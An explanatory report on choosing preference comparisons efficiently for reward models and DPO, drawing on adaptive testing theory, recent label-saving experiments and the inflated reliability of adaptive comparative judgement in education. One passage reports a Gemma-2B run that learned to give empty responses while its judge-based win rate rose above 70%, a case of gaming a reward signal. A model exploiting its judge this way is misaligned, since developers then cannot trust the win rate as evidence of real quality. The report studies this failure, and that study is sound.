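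For the two-parameter model, Chang and Ying had to require that discriminations stay between two fixed positive limits. They constructed a test in which discrimination grows as the cube of the question number. After an unlucky run of wrong answers, the estimate can get stuck more than one unit below the true ability, even if every later answer is right, because each new question is so discriminating that a right answer barely moves the estimate. Discrimination can also shrink too fast. If it falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total information never exceeds about 0.41, however long the test. Chang and Ying conclude that testers should use less discriminating questions first and save the more discriminating ones for later, when the estimate is good enough to choose them at the right difficulty.

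Suppose a test fails when its final estimate misses the true ability by more than a margin ε. In *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing*, Kim, Ahn and Min (2025) proved that always asking the question with the most Fisher information at the current estimate makes the probability of failure fall exponentially, at a rate of about Iε²/2 per question, where I is the information of the best possible question. No method whose estimates converge to the truth can achieve a faster rate in the long run, apart from terms that become negligible for small ε. With logistic answers and a margin of 0.2, the probability of failure eventually halves about every 139 questions.

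The proof assumes that the test measures a single ability, that answers depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, through a curve the tester knows, and that the best question is available. In a simulation with a margin of 0.2 and a permitted error rate of 5%, the method needed 792 questions on average. Choosing questions at random, with difficulties within one unit of the true ability, took 849. The optimal rule saved only 7% because the random questions were already fairly well matched. Both totals are far more questions than anyone would answer in one sitting, and the theorem doesn't establish which method is best for a test of 20 questions.

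Li and Zhao (2024) proved in *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* that, even with several unknowns, rules in a broad class that look only one question ahead, including A- and D-optimal selection, don't neglect combinations of questions needed later. If a rule neglects some direction, the variance in that direction stays large, so a question about it eventually gets the highest score. The estimates converge, and the share of each kind of question approaches the best share for the chosen criterion. The criterion has to match the goal, so A-optimal selection is the right choice for minimizing the mean squared error of the estimates, and D-optimal selection may do worse.

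The theory covers adaptive tests of several abilities and rankings under the Bradley-Terry model. It requires a finite set of questions, parameters within a bounded region, and questions that together determine all the parameters. For Bradley-Terry rankings, the last condition means that a chain of possible comparisons must connect every item to every other. A public site that compares chatbots can easily satisfy this, but ordinary preference data can't if every response has its own score. A reward that is linear in known features avoids this problem, because the comparisons then only need to vary in all the features.

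All of these theorems assume that the model of the answers is correct, including local independence, and describe what happens as the number of answers grows without limit.

### The last layer of a reward model

A neural reward model isn't linear in any features the developer knows beforehand. Calculating the information for all its parameters is also impractical, because with 8 billion parameters the information matrix would have 64 billion billion entries.

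Shen and colleagues rely on the last layer of a reward model usually being linear. The earlier layers turn the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them. If the developer treats these numbers as known features, the formulas above apply unchanged. With 4,096 features, they require a matrix of about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle.

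Each round of their procedure begins with 500 prompts and ten responses to each, or 22,500 possible pairs. The current reward model supplies the features and the value of p for each pair. The developer selects between 125 and 1,000 pairs, obtains the labels and retrains the whole network. A variant adds the information from earlier rounds before selecting new pairs. Using another reward model in place of annotators, Shen and colleagues found that both versions needed fewer labels to learn than the other selection rules they tried.

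Finding the best batch exactly would require checking too many subsets to be practical. The approximation starts with every candidate included, calculates how much the determinant would change if each pair in turn were given slightly less weight, and keeps the pairs with the largest effect. The scores account for which kinds of pair are common among the candidates. But each pair is scored separately, so two copies of the same pair get the same score and can both enter the batch.

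The textbook extends the approach to direct preference optimization. It assumes that the logarithm of a response's probability is linear in the last-layer features, apart from a constant for each prompt. The information matrix then has the same form, and the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to d/√n, where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. This guarantee covers only the weights of the linear approximation, not the rest of the network.

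Shen and colleagues call the last-layer method a heuristic. They suggest it works because the representations inside a large language model are already close to linear features of quality, and they acknowledge that it depends on those representations being informative. The approximation treats the earlier layers as certainly right, so it can undervalue the comparisons that matter most. For example, if two medical answers differ only in a drug dose and the network hasn't learned to represent the difference, their features are nearly the same. Then x is close to zero, and the formula treats the pair as a near-duplicate. An expert would see that one dose is dangerous, and the expert's label could have taught the network to represent the difference.

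Retraining creates a second problem. Changing the earlier layers changes the features of every response, so a covariance matrix from the previous round no longer describes the uncertainty about the new weights. Developers can recalculate the matrix with the new features, but they chose the earlier pairs using the old ones. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) avoids this by freezing the language model and training only the linear last layer, which makes it possible to prove a limit on the number of comparisons needed. However, the model then cannot learn any distinction that its features lack, whatever labels it receives.

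To include uncertainty about the earlier layers as well as the last, one can replace x with the difference between the two scores' gradients. Each gradient describes how a score would change if any parameter in the network changed slightly, so the measure is accurate only while the parameters stay close to their current values. In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues name this reliance on local approximations as a weakness of optimal-design methods for reward models in general. It is most serious in the first rounds of training, when the parameters will still change a lot.

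## Whether adaptive selection saves preference labels

The formulas for choosing comparisons predict how much an answer will reduce uncertainty about a reward. To test whether these formulas save labels, researchers train one model on chosen comparisons and another on the same number of random ones. Chosen comparisons have usually produced a more accurate reward model. Results for the final language model are much less consistent, and some selection rules have done worse than random selection. In most of these experiments, another model supplied the labels.

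### The accuracy of the reward model

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods. Besides D-optimal selection, they tried picking the pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict, picking those with the largest predicted difference in score, and spreading the comparisons widely without using the reward model's predictions, as Mukherjee and colleagues had done in 2024. The reward models were small networks that scored text representations from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B. The prompts came from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. The test used 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each, and the existing reward models that stood in for annotators also provided the "true" scores. The researchers measured how well each trained reward model ranked the responses and how good its top choice was.

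D-optimal selection outperformed the other methods, and its results varied less across five repetitions. It did better with smaller batches, because the researchers could retrain the reward model more often. The other methods showed no clear trend with batch size.

Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. Shen and colleagues also let the methods choose pairs of responses to different prompts. D-optimal selection again did best, and in most cases every method learned faster than from same-prompt pairs. The method that picks the least predictable pairs improved the most, perhaps because it tends to select near-duplicates, which are rarer among responses to different prompts. It is unclear how well this would work with people, who would have to decide whether an answer about boiling eggs is better than one about South African politics. Standard DPO also can't use these comparisons,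 because its constant differs between prompts and no longer cancels.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that D-optimal selection wastes labels on questions that are already settled. Suppose a reward model estimates that response A is 3 points better than response B, give or take 2. The estimate is imprecise, but A is almost certainly better. If the estimate is 0.1, give or take 0.5, either response could be better. The paper's selection rule is to subtract the size of the estimated difference from the width of the uncertainty and ask about the pair with the highest result.

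Adaptive selection can save many labels when the items in a few pairs are much closer than in the rest. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs. In 99 of them the two items differ by 1 point, and in the other they differ by 0.1. The number of labels needed to order a pair is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the difference, so the close pair needs about 100 times as many as each of the others. If every estimate is kept equally precise, all 100 pairs get that many labels, and the total is about 10,000 times what one of the easier pairs needs. If labeling stops on each pair once its order is settled, the total is about 200 times what one of the easier pairs needs.

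The researchers tested their rule on existing human choices in Anthropic's data, using a frozen Gemma 2 model and 50 repetitions. The rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out choices than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little, while picking the least predictable pairs improved accuracy slowly at first and caught up later.

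*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) used a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, with another reward model as the annotator. Its selection rule pairs a response that may be the best with one that is also strong or whose chance of beating it is uncertain. After 1,400 comparisons, the trained reward model's accuracy was 56.1% with random pairs and 57.7% to 59.7% with five versions of the rule. After 3,500 comparisons, it was 54.9% with random pairs and 58.7% to 63.5% with the rule. The larger gap comes from a single run, in which the model trained on random pairs did worse than the average of the earlier runs despite having more data, so some of the gap may be luck.

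*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) found a very large saving in a simulation without any language model. The simulation gave 100 imaginary items true scores and generated choices between them, including ties. The paper's method, Swiss InfoGain, is based on the Swiss system of chess tournaments, in which players with similar results meet in each round. The method starts with random pairs and then favours pairs with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the first item wins. The baselines included random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model, counting wins, Elo ratings, an ordinary Swiss tournament and a round robin of all 4,950 possible pairs.

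With about 550 comparisons, only the two full Swiss methods consistently recovered the true scores better than random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model. In tests with budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, random pairs needed more than 17,500 to beat Swiss InfoGain, which needed fewer than 2,500 on average, about 86% fewer. Above 15,000 comparisons, counting wins in repeated round robins did better still.

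A developer is unlikely to save 86% on a reward model. With 2,500 comparisons of 100 items, each simulated item appears 50 times. A chatbot might appear that often on a public ranking site, but a response in preference data typically appears once. Each simulated item also has its own score, so there are no near-duplicates whose comparison would give the model no information about other items. That makes p(1 − p) a much better guide in the simulation than it is for responses with shared features.

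### The quality of the trained language model

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, evaluated the language model itself. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the responses for each new round of comparisons. Reward models or versions of GPT-5 provided the labels. The main measure was the win rate, or how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to one from the model before DPO. They also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to see whether training damaged the model's general abilities.

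The selection rule gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs. Across the 27 reported combinations of model, judge and dataset, random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 and the selection rule in 10. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between the three runs in each condition. Random pairs did better in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. In one of these, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85% on harmlessness with random pairs and 66% with selected ones.

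Selection helped most clearly where training tended to collapse. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with the reward model Beaver as its judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random pairs and didn't fall with selected pairs. The standard deviation with random pairs was 15.9 points, about what one collapsed run in three would produce. The pattern was similar with another judge, DeBERTa, but selection didn't always help. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, Gemma-2B lost over 9 points under both methods with the judge Skywork. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points on the same dataset with selected pairs and gained 1 with random pairs.

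Selection was also slow. On an H200 GPU, a cycle of choosing comparisons and updating the model took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds with random pairs. If the GPU costs $5 an hour, the extra time costs about 24 cents per cycle. That is a lot compared with the price of a language model's judgement, which is less than a cent, but not compared with the price of a human one, which Lambert puts at a dollar or more.

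These results are evidence against one rule, adapted from Muldrew and colleagues (2024), but they don't test the information rule of adaptive testing. The rule first picks the prompts for which the model's own responses are most unpredictable. This measures uncertainty about what the model will write, not about what people prefer. It then picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. If that difference is 3, the predicted probability p that the better response wins is 95%, and p(1 − p) is 0.045, compared with a maximum of 0.25. Selecting by Fisher information would favour such a pair only if the estimated difference were very uncertain, which the rule doesn't measure.

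*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) included a rule closer to the information criterion and measured its effect on both kinds of model. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight language models wrote responses. Each method chose one pair of responses per prompt, and a language model judged the responses. The researchers then used each set of pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table shows the percentage-point gains over the starting model on one benchmark for reward models and the average gains on four benchmarks for language models.

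| How the method chooses a pair | Gain of the reward model | Gain of the DPO model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| InfoMax: the most uncertainty about which response wins | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two responses that may each be the best | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| DRTS: one response that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB: the largest plausible gap in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |
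| DeltaQwen: always a 32-billion-parameter model over a 0.6-billion one, without a judge | 10.0 | 13.7 |

InfoMax produced a reward model that scored 1.9 points higthan the one from random pairs, just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues require for a significant difference. Its language model scored 3.0 points lower, well over their threshold of 0.8 for that measure. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two methods designed to find pairs with large gaps in quality, beat random pairs on both measures. DPO produced a better language model with 5,000 to 10,000 of their comparisons than with 60,000 random ones.

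The most surprising results came from DeltaQwen, which assumes that the larger model's response is always better, so nobody has to judge the responses. It gave the best average result for DPO but the worst reward model. Much of its lead over DRTS came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Still, DPO training can evidently benefit from pairs whose labels carry no new information about anyone's preferences. A clear contrast between a good and a bad response may show the model what to write, even if every annotator would predictably choose the good one.

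These rankings partly depend on the training algorithm. When Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related methods, IPO and SimPO, random pairs performed much better, but only with a large dataset. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best methods and needed fewer comparisons. DeltaQwen's results dropped sharply.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of a Gemma model trained on 200,000. They extrapolate that a million labels could eventually be as effective as a billion. Their system chooses comparisons by expected information, but it also updates both models continually as choices arrive and adds a small positive amount to each reward signal, whereas the baseline learned from a fixed dataset. The saving from choosing comparisons alone could therefore be much smaller than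 tenfold.

### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement, since InfoMax beat random pairs on one measure and lost to them on the other. It can't explain why large predicted gaps helped the language model in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments but not in Oh and colleagues'. The pool of candidates probably matters too. With 30 models of very different sizes, a large predicted gap often corresponds to a real one. In online DPO, all the candidates come from the model being trained, so they are more alike, and that same model predicts which is better. Oh and colleagues suggest that such candidates are already so relevant to the model's current behaviour that random pairs are informative enough to train it.

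Oh and colleagues also suggest that strong base models have less room to improve because they learned most of what they need before this stage. This fits the collapses of Gemma-2B, but Melikidze and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model gained a lot from selection, and it was larger than any model Oh and colleagues used. The strength of the base model therefore can't be the whole explanation. Oh and colleagues leave open what would happen with models of 70 billion parameters or more.

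Simulated labels can make adaptive selection look better or worse than it would with human labels. A reward model that always picks the higher-scoring response is consistent even when the scores differ by only 0.01, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model a person would choose almost at random. An experiment with a perfectly consistent judge therefore exaggerates the value of close comparisons. But human labels are also noisy and expensive to repeat, which is one reason to choose comparisons carefully, and a consistent judge removes that reason.

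### When a better reward estimate gives a better policy

Developers usually want a good reward model for the sake of the language model they train with it, which researchers call the policy. Some errors in the reward barely affect the policy, while others ruin it. Suppose a policy can give each response any probability, and training maximizes the expected reward minus the usual penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. If the estimated rewards contain small errors, the loss compared with the best policy is approximately

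loss ≈ variance of the errors / (2β)

where each response counts in proportion to its probability under the best policy. If every reward is too high by the same amount, the variance is zero and the policy is unaffected.

For example, suppose β is 1 and the best policy gives each of two good responses 49.5% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. Overestimating a good response by 1 point lowers the objective by 0.11, while overestimating the bad one by 1 point lowers it by only 0.01. Small errors therefore matter most for responses that the policy gives often. But overestimating a good response by 5 points lowers the objective by 0.66, while overestimating the bad one by 5 points lowers it by 2.1, because the policy would then give the bad response 60% of the time. A reward model can therefore rank most responses correctly and still lead to a poor policy if it greatly overestimates a few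 bad ones.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, turned the case of small errors into a selection rule for DPO. They weight the uncertainty about each combination of parameters by how much that combination changes the policy, and choose comparisons to make the weighted total small. In symbols, they minimize

trace(I × Σ)

where Σ is approximately the covariance matrix of the parameters and I is the Fisher information of the policy, which measures how strongly its probabilities depend on each parameter. They proved that the shortfall in the objective is at most a constant times this trace divided by the number of comparisons, once there are enough of them, and that no method of estimation can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the policy class contains the best policy.

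Applying these weights doesn't change how D-optimal selection ranks comparisons, because the determinant of I × Σ is the determinant of I times the determinant of Σ, and the first factor is the same whichever comparisons the developer chooses. The same property makes D-optimality insensitive to the units of a feature. It also means that the rule gives no priority to reducing the errors that most affect the policy.

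The weights depend on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so Han and colleagues use the starting policy instead. In simulations, this worked almost as well as using the best policy itself. Comparisons often worked poorly when they mostly used responses the starting policy was already likely to give. Han and colleagues also trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using 175 comparisons chosen from 1,000 prompts. These gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and drift from the starting model than the first 175 on the list.

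In a test closer to ordinary practice, Han and colleagues chose 50% or 60% of the 160,800 human comparisons in Anthropic's data and used them to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. GPT-4.1 preferred this model's responses more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. The researchers chose all of these comparisons before looking at any answers, so the gains come from good design and don't show that adapting to each answer helps.

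*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* aims instead to put every pair in the right order. Misordering two nearly equal responses then counts as much as ranking a dangerous response above a helpful one. The first mistake does little harm to the policy, so labels that settle near-ties may improve the accuracy score more than the final model. The researchers tested one practical use by having their reward models pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Other reward models scored the responses picked with the paper's method higher than those picked with the alternatives, although some confidence intervals included zero. The paper leaves open how much a better reward model improves a language model trained with it.

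Greater precision doesn't help if the labels reward the wrong thing. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with Beaver as the judge, in one run the model ended up giving empty responses to all 16 sampled prompts, while its win rate rose above 70%. More informative comparisons would only have taught the model this judge's preference faster.

### How much of the evidence comes from people

Shen, Oh, Melikidze and Cercola, each with colleagues, used models as annotators, and Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated the choices. Han and colleagues used human choices, and so did *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, but Anthropic had collected those choices years earlier. None of these seven studies had people answer comparisons that a rule had just selected for them.

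Recorded choices are better evidence about human preferences than a model's verdicts, but they are a limited test of adaptive selection. The rule can select only pairs that someone has already judged, and selecting a pair again returns the same answer. In the example of the 100 pairs, settling the close pair takes many separate answers, which recorded data can't supply. Recorded data also don't show whether selected comparisons are harder to answer than random ones. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less likely to repeat a choice if their preference had been slight. A rule that selects near-ties may therefore collect less reliable answers, and annotators might also take longer over each one.

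*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested adaptive selection with human labels on a different task, detecting hate speech on TikTok, in which annotators classify single texts. The result was discouraging, as none of the four selection rules reliably beat random sampling, whether people or language models provided the labels. The best rule did slightly better than random in most conditions, but using a cheaper annotator made a bigger difference. 530 selected human labels cost $44, while 25,000 labels from a language model cost $29 and trained a better classifier in three of four cases.

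## Why adaptive selection can overstate reliability

Teachers and examiners used adaptive comparisons before AI developers did. In adaptive comparative judgement, judges see two pieces of student work at a time and say which is better. An algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the judges' choices into a score for each piece. Early users reported very high reliability from few comparisons, but later studies found that the pairing algorithm had inflated the figures.

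### Adaptive comparative judgement

*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a large early trial run by Goldsmiths, University of London. Twenty-eight judges, most of them teachers, compared 357 design portfolios in rounds. The first round paired portfolios at random, and the next three paired those with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, the software estimated a Bradley-Terry score for each portfolio and searched for pairs about 0.67 points apart. At that distance, the better portfolio wins about two times in three, and the comparison provides 90% of the maximum Fisher information.

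The trial reported a reliability of 0.95 after its judges compared less than 6% of the possible pairs. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays. Alastair Pollitt had helped develop the algorithm.

The usual statistic in this field is scale separation reliability:

reliability = (observed variance of the scores − mean error variance) / observed variance

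The mean error variance is the average of the squared standard errors. In the portfolio trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, so the reliability was about (9 − 0.45)/9 = 0.95. The formula assumes that scores vary only because of real differences in quality and the random error that the standard errors describe, so it counts spread from any other source as real differences.

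### How luck stretches the scale

Suppose the judges decide by tossing coins, so the results contain no information about quality. One essay happens to win three of its first four comparisons, against opponents with a score of 0. Its estimated score is the logarithm of its odds of winning, log(3/1) = 1.10. It then wins four of its next eight comparisons, the average result for a coin.

If the later opponents are chosen at random, their average score is still about 0. The essay has now won seven of twelve comparisons, so its score falls to log(7/5) = 0.34, and most of the effect of its early luck is gone.

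An adaptive algorithm instead pairs the essay with others that score about 1.10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an essay at 1.10 should win half of these comparisons, and it does, so its score stays at 1.10. None of the new comparisons tests whether the early winners as a group are scored too high.

The standard error is about 0.6 in both cases. Now suppose that half of the essays have this history and the other half have the reverse, with one early win and a score of −1.10. The observed variance is 1.21 and the error variance is 0.36, so the reliability is 0.70, even though the judges decided by coin toss. With random pairs, the observed variance would be only 0.11, which is less than the error variance, so the formula would not indicate any real differences. This example holds the opponents' scores fixed for simplicity, but full simulations show the same effect. Bramley and Wheadon (2015),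 in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, found that random data could produce reliabilities above 0.8.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, show that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same estimates for a given set of comparisons and answers whether the pairs were chosen by an algorithm or at random. The problem is that adaptive selection changes how often misleading sets of answers occur. They compare this to estimating a probability by continuing until a fixed number of successes. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin until the first head and then divides heads by tosses, the result averages 0.69. With a fixed number of tosses, it averages 0.50.

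Ordinary adaptive tests largely avoid this problem. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022), in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, point out that calibration fixes the difficulty of each question before the test. A student who does well by luck gets harder questions and soon starts to fail them. In adaptive comparative judgement, an essay that wins by luck is compared with others that also won by luck, so its inflated score is less likely to be corrected.

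### The evidence from real essays

Pollitt objected that the simulations didn't resemble real assessments, in which essays may differ much more in quality. But Pollitt's estimate of a realistic spread came from earlier adaptive studies, so the argument is circular if adaptive pairing had exaggerated the spread of scores in those studies too.

In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) therefore tested the method on 150 essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes the essays as diary entries or blogs of about 500 words. Eighteen examiners compared them in adaptive pairs, with each essay appearing about 14 times. They also compared 20 of the essays in almost every possible pairing, which showed how far apart those essays were without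 adaptive selection. Another 16 examiners compared all 150 essays in random pairs, with each essay appearing about 13 times.

In the final journal version, the adaptive study had a reported reliability of 0.97. Correcting for the stretching of the scale reduced it to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the study with random pairs. (The conference paper gave 0.82 and 0.70 for the last two.) Adaptive pairing may therefore have added some real precision, but much less than one would expect from the reported 0.97. The scores from random pairs also agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. Different examiners judged the essays in the two studies, so this small difference isn't strong evidence that random pairing is better.

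The spread of the scores shows the stretching more directly. Hamilton and Tawn's reanalysis lists a standard deviation of 4.65 for the adaptive study, 1.77 for the random one and 1.52 for all the data combined. If two essays are one standard deviation apart, the adaptive scale predicts that the better one wins 99% of the time, while the combined scale predicts 82%. The adaptive study alone also had a higher reported reliability than the combined data, even though the combined data had more than twice as many judgements per essay, which should normally make the scores more reliable.

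A simple check is to have a second panel judge the same work separately. Kimbell reports on two panels that ranked International Baccalaureate essays, each with a reliability of 0.95. If both had measured the same quality that precisely, their scores should have correlated at about 0.95, but the correlation was 0.64. Stretching may explain part of the gap, and the panels may also have valued different things. Two studies of mathematics work found closer agreement, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 and reliabilities of around 0.9.

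### Ways to correct the problem

Kimbell describes a revised algorithm by Rangel-Smith and Lynch (2018), which sets a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 points between paired essays. They recommend at least 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 with a gap of 2.5, before trusting the reliability figure. Tom Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 and 15 rounds would remove the inflation in reliability, but asked whether adaptive pairing would still be worth using.

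How much adaptive pairing helps depends on how much the essays really differ. Bramley considers a standard deviation of 1.9 realistic. At that spread, a random pair gives on average 50% of the maximum Fisher information. A pair 1.5 points apart gives 60%, a modest gain, while a pair 2.5 points apart gives only 28%. If the standard deviation is 6.6, the value that Rangel-Smith and Lynch associate with expert judges, random pairs average only 17%, and adaptive pairing can save many comparisons.

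Verhavert and colleagues made comparative judgement work more like an adaptive test by comparing new essays with a fixed reference set. They calibrated 140 economics essays using near-random pairs, then kept those scores fixed and compared 20 other essays with them adaptively. When the reference set had a reliability of 0.91, the standard deviation of the 20 essays' scores was 2.2 to 2.3, close to the 2.15 in the original assessment. When the reference set had a reliability of 0.50, the standard deviation rose to between 3.0 and 3.4. Fixing the reference scores therefore doesn't help much if they are inaccurate.

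In a simulation with 20 comparisons per new essay, average reliability was 0.93 with this method and 0.77 with near-random pairs, and the method did not inflate the spread of scores. These figures exclude the work of calibrating the reference set, so the method makes most sense when the set can be reused.

To improve the estimates, Hamilton and Tawn recommend adding a small fraction of an imaginary win and loss between every pair of essays. With 150 essays and their setting α = 0.3, each essay gains about 0.002 wins and 0.002 losses against every other. The algorithm rarely compares essays at the top of the scale with essays at the bottom. The imaginary results connect them, which pulls the extreme scores inwards. The table shows the standard deviation of the GCSE essay scores under this method and two others.

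| Estimation method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.60 | no finite value | 1.52 |
| Correction most common in this field | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary results, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Imaginary results, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The common correction hardly helps when pairs are chosen adaptively. The new correction's stronger setting works well for those pairs but shrinks the scores from random pairs too much, so no single setting suits every way of choosing pairs.

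Hamilton and Tawn therefore also propose estimating the bias by simulation. An analyst treats the estimated scores as true, simulates 40 complete assessments with the same pairing rule, and measures how far the new estimates differ from the scores that generated them. If an essay with a score of 2.0 is estimated at 2.6 on average, the correction reduces its score to 1.4. The correction removed nearly all of the bias in simulated Swiss tournaments, but it requires the exact pairing rule, which wasn't available for the GCSE essays.

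To estimate reliability, an analyst can split the judges into two random groups, fit a scale to each group's answers and correlate the scores. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, repeat this 100 times and take the median. The result tends to understate reliability because each scale uses only half of the data. Adaptive selection may also inflate it, because the algorithm used both groups' answers to choose each group's pairs. Using two panels that work separately from the start avoids this inflation.

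### How many comparisons an essay needs

Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education. Where each item appeared fewer than 52 times, mean reliability was 0.92 in the 19 adaptive sets and 0.85 in the 32 non-adaptive ones. The sets involved different work and different judges, so adaptive pairing may not explain the whole difference.

For non-adaptive studies, they conclude that ten comparisons per essay are generally enough. Each comparison involves two essays, so each essay appears 20 times on average. They also advise aiming for a reliability of at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. An earlier meta-analysis they cite gives the numbers needed for particular reliabilities. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) instead examines how many times an essay must appear before the reliability figure is itself accurate.

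| Aim | Appearances per essay | Comparisons for 100 essays |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 0.70 | 10 to 14 | 500 to 700 |
| General guideline from Kinnear and colleagues | 20 | 1,000 |
| Reliability of 0.90 | 26 to 37 | 1,300 to 1,850 |
| An accurate reliability figure | 41 | 2,050 |

The last number is conservative because it comes from simulations of only 20 items that differ little in quality. Larger or more varied sets usually need fewer appearances.

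### What this means for AI preference data

None of these studies used AI responses, so the lessons for preference data are inferences. They apply most directly when each item has its own score, as when developers rank chatbots by comparing those with similar results. They apply less directly to an ordinary reward model, which predicts scores from features that many responses share.

Chance can still exaggerate the spread of such a model's scores. Suppose that annotators choose at random, but early results happen to give detail and friendliness a weight of 1 each, when both should be 0. A rule that selects pairs with 50% predictions will choose those in which one response is more detailed and the other is friendlier by the same amount. The annotators split evenly, as the model predicted, so both weights stay at 1. D-optimal selection should be less vulnerable, because it will eventually test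 the sum of the two weights as well.

Stretched scores affect training even if they rank the responses correctly. Multiplying every reward by three has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty β by three, so the language model moves further from its starting point than the developer intended. Raising β can compensate if all rewards are stretched equally, but Hamilton and Tawn found the largest bias at the extremes of the scale, so a single change to β can't correct it.

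Developers can guard against this by setting aside some randomly chosen comparisons before adaptive selection begins and using them only for evaluation. Most of the experiments on saving labels already measured their models on separate test data. Holding back some of the adaptively chosen comparisons isn't a good substitute, because the selection rule may have picked them for being hard to predict. With 1,000 random comparisons, which cost $1,000 at a dollar each, a developer can measure an accuracy of 70% to within about 3 percentage points.

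Accuracy alone won't reveal stretching, because multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change which response the model prefers. The developer can also use the random comparisons to estimate a in

log-odds of the annotator's choice = a × predicted difference in score

If the scale is right, a is close to 1. If the scores are three times too far apart, a is about one third, and annotators choose the favoured response only 73% of the time when the model predicts 95%. Noise in the scores also lowers a, so a low value shows that the model is overconfident but not why.

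It is also risky to stop when a standard error computed from the adaptive data looks small enough. In the coin-tossing example, the standard error was 0.60 while the actual error was 1.10. *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement* (Gürel, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) studied stopping rules for essays with standard errors of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Even with perfectly matched opponents whose scores are known, reaching 0.40 takes 25 comparisons per essay and reaching 0.30 takes 45. Limits this strict provide some protection because they require a lot of data, but a looser limit could end collection while the scores still reflect early luck.

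A developer could instead stop when results on the random comparisons no longer improve. But checking the same set after every round can inflate the final result, because the developer may stop when the model happens to do well on that set by chance. A second random set, used only once at the end, would give a fairer final figure.

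## Annotator ability and what it measures

The Bradley-Terry model treats all annotators as interchangeable, but some read both responses carefully, some skim, and some favour whichever response is on the left. A model that estimates these differences can give careful annotators more weight and help developers decide which annotators to keep or ask. But without an answer key, it can only compare annotators with one another, so its estimates are easy to misread.

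### How annotators differ

Annotators can differ in at least five ways:

- **Severity** is a tendency to rate everything low.
- **Discrimination** is how sharply an annotator's answers change with the difference in quality.
- **Left-right bias** is a tendency to choose the response on one side, whatever it contains.
- **Use of ties** varies because some people call close comparisons equal, while others always pick a winner.
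- **Use of the rating scale** varies because some people give mostly middle scores and others mostly extreme ones.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected expert judgements of aesthetic quality, both as ratings from 1 to 5 and as comparisons. Each expert's average rating fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. In comparisons, experts chose the first option between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time and declared ties between 0% and 25.7%. The experts' rankings were closer to the consensus when they compared than when they rated.

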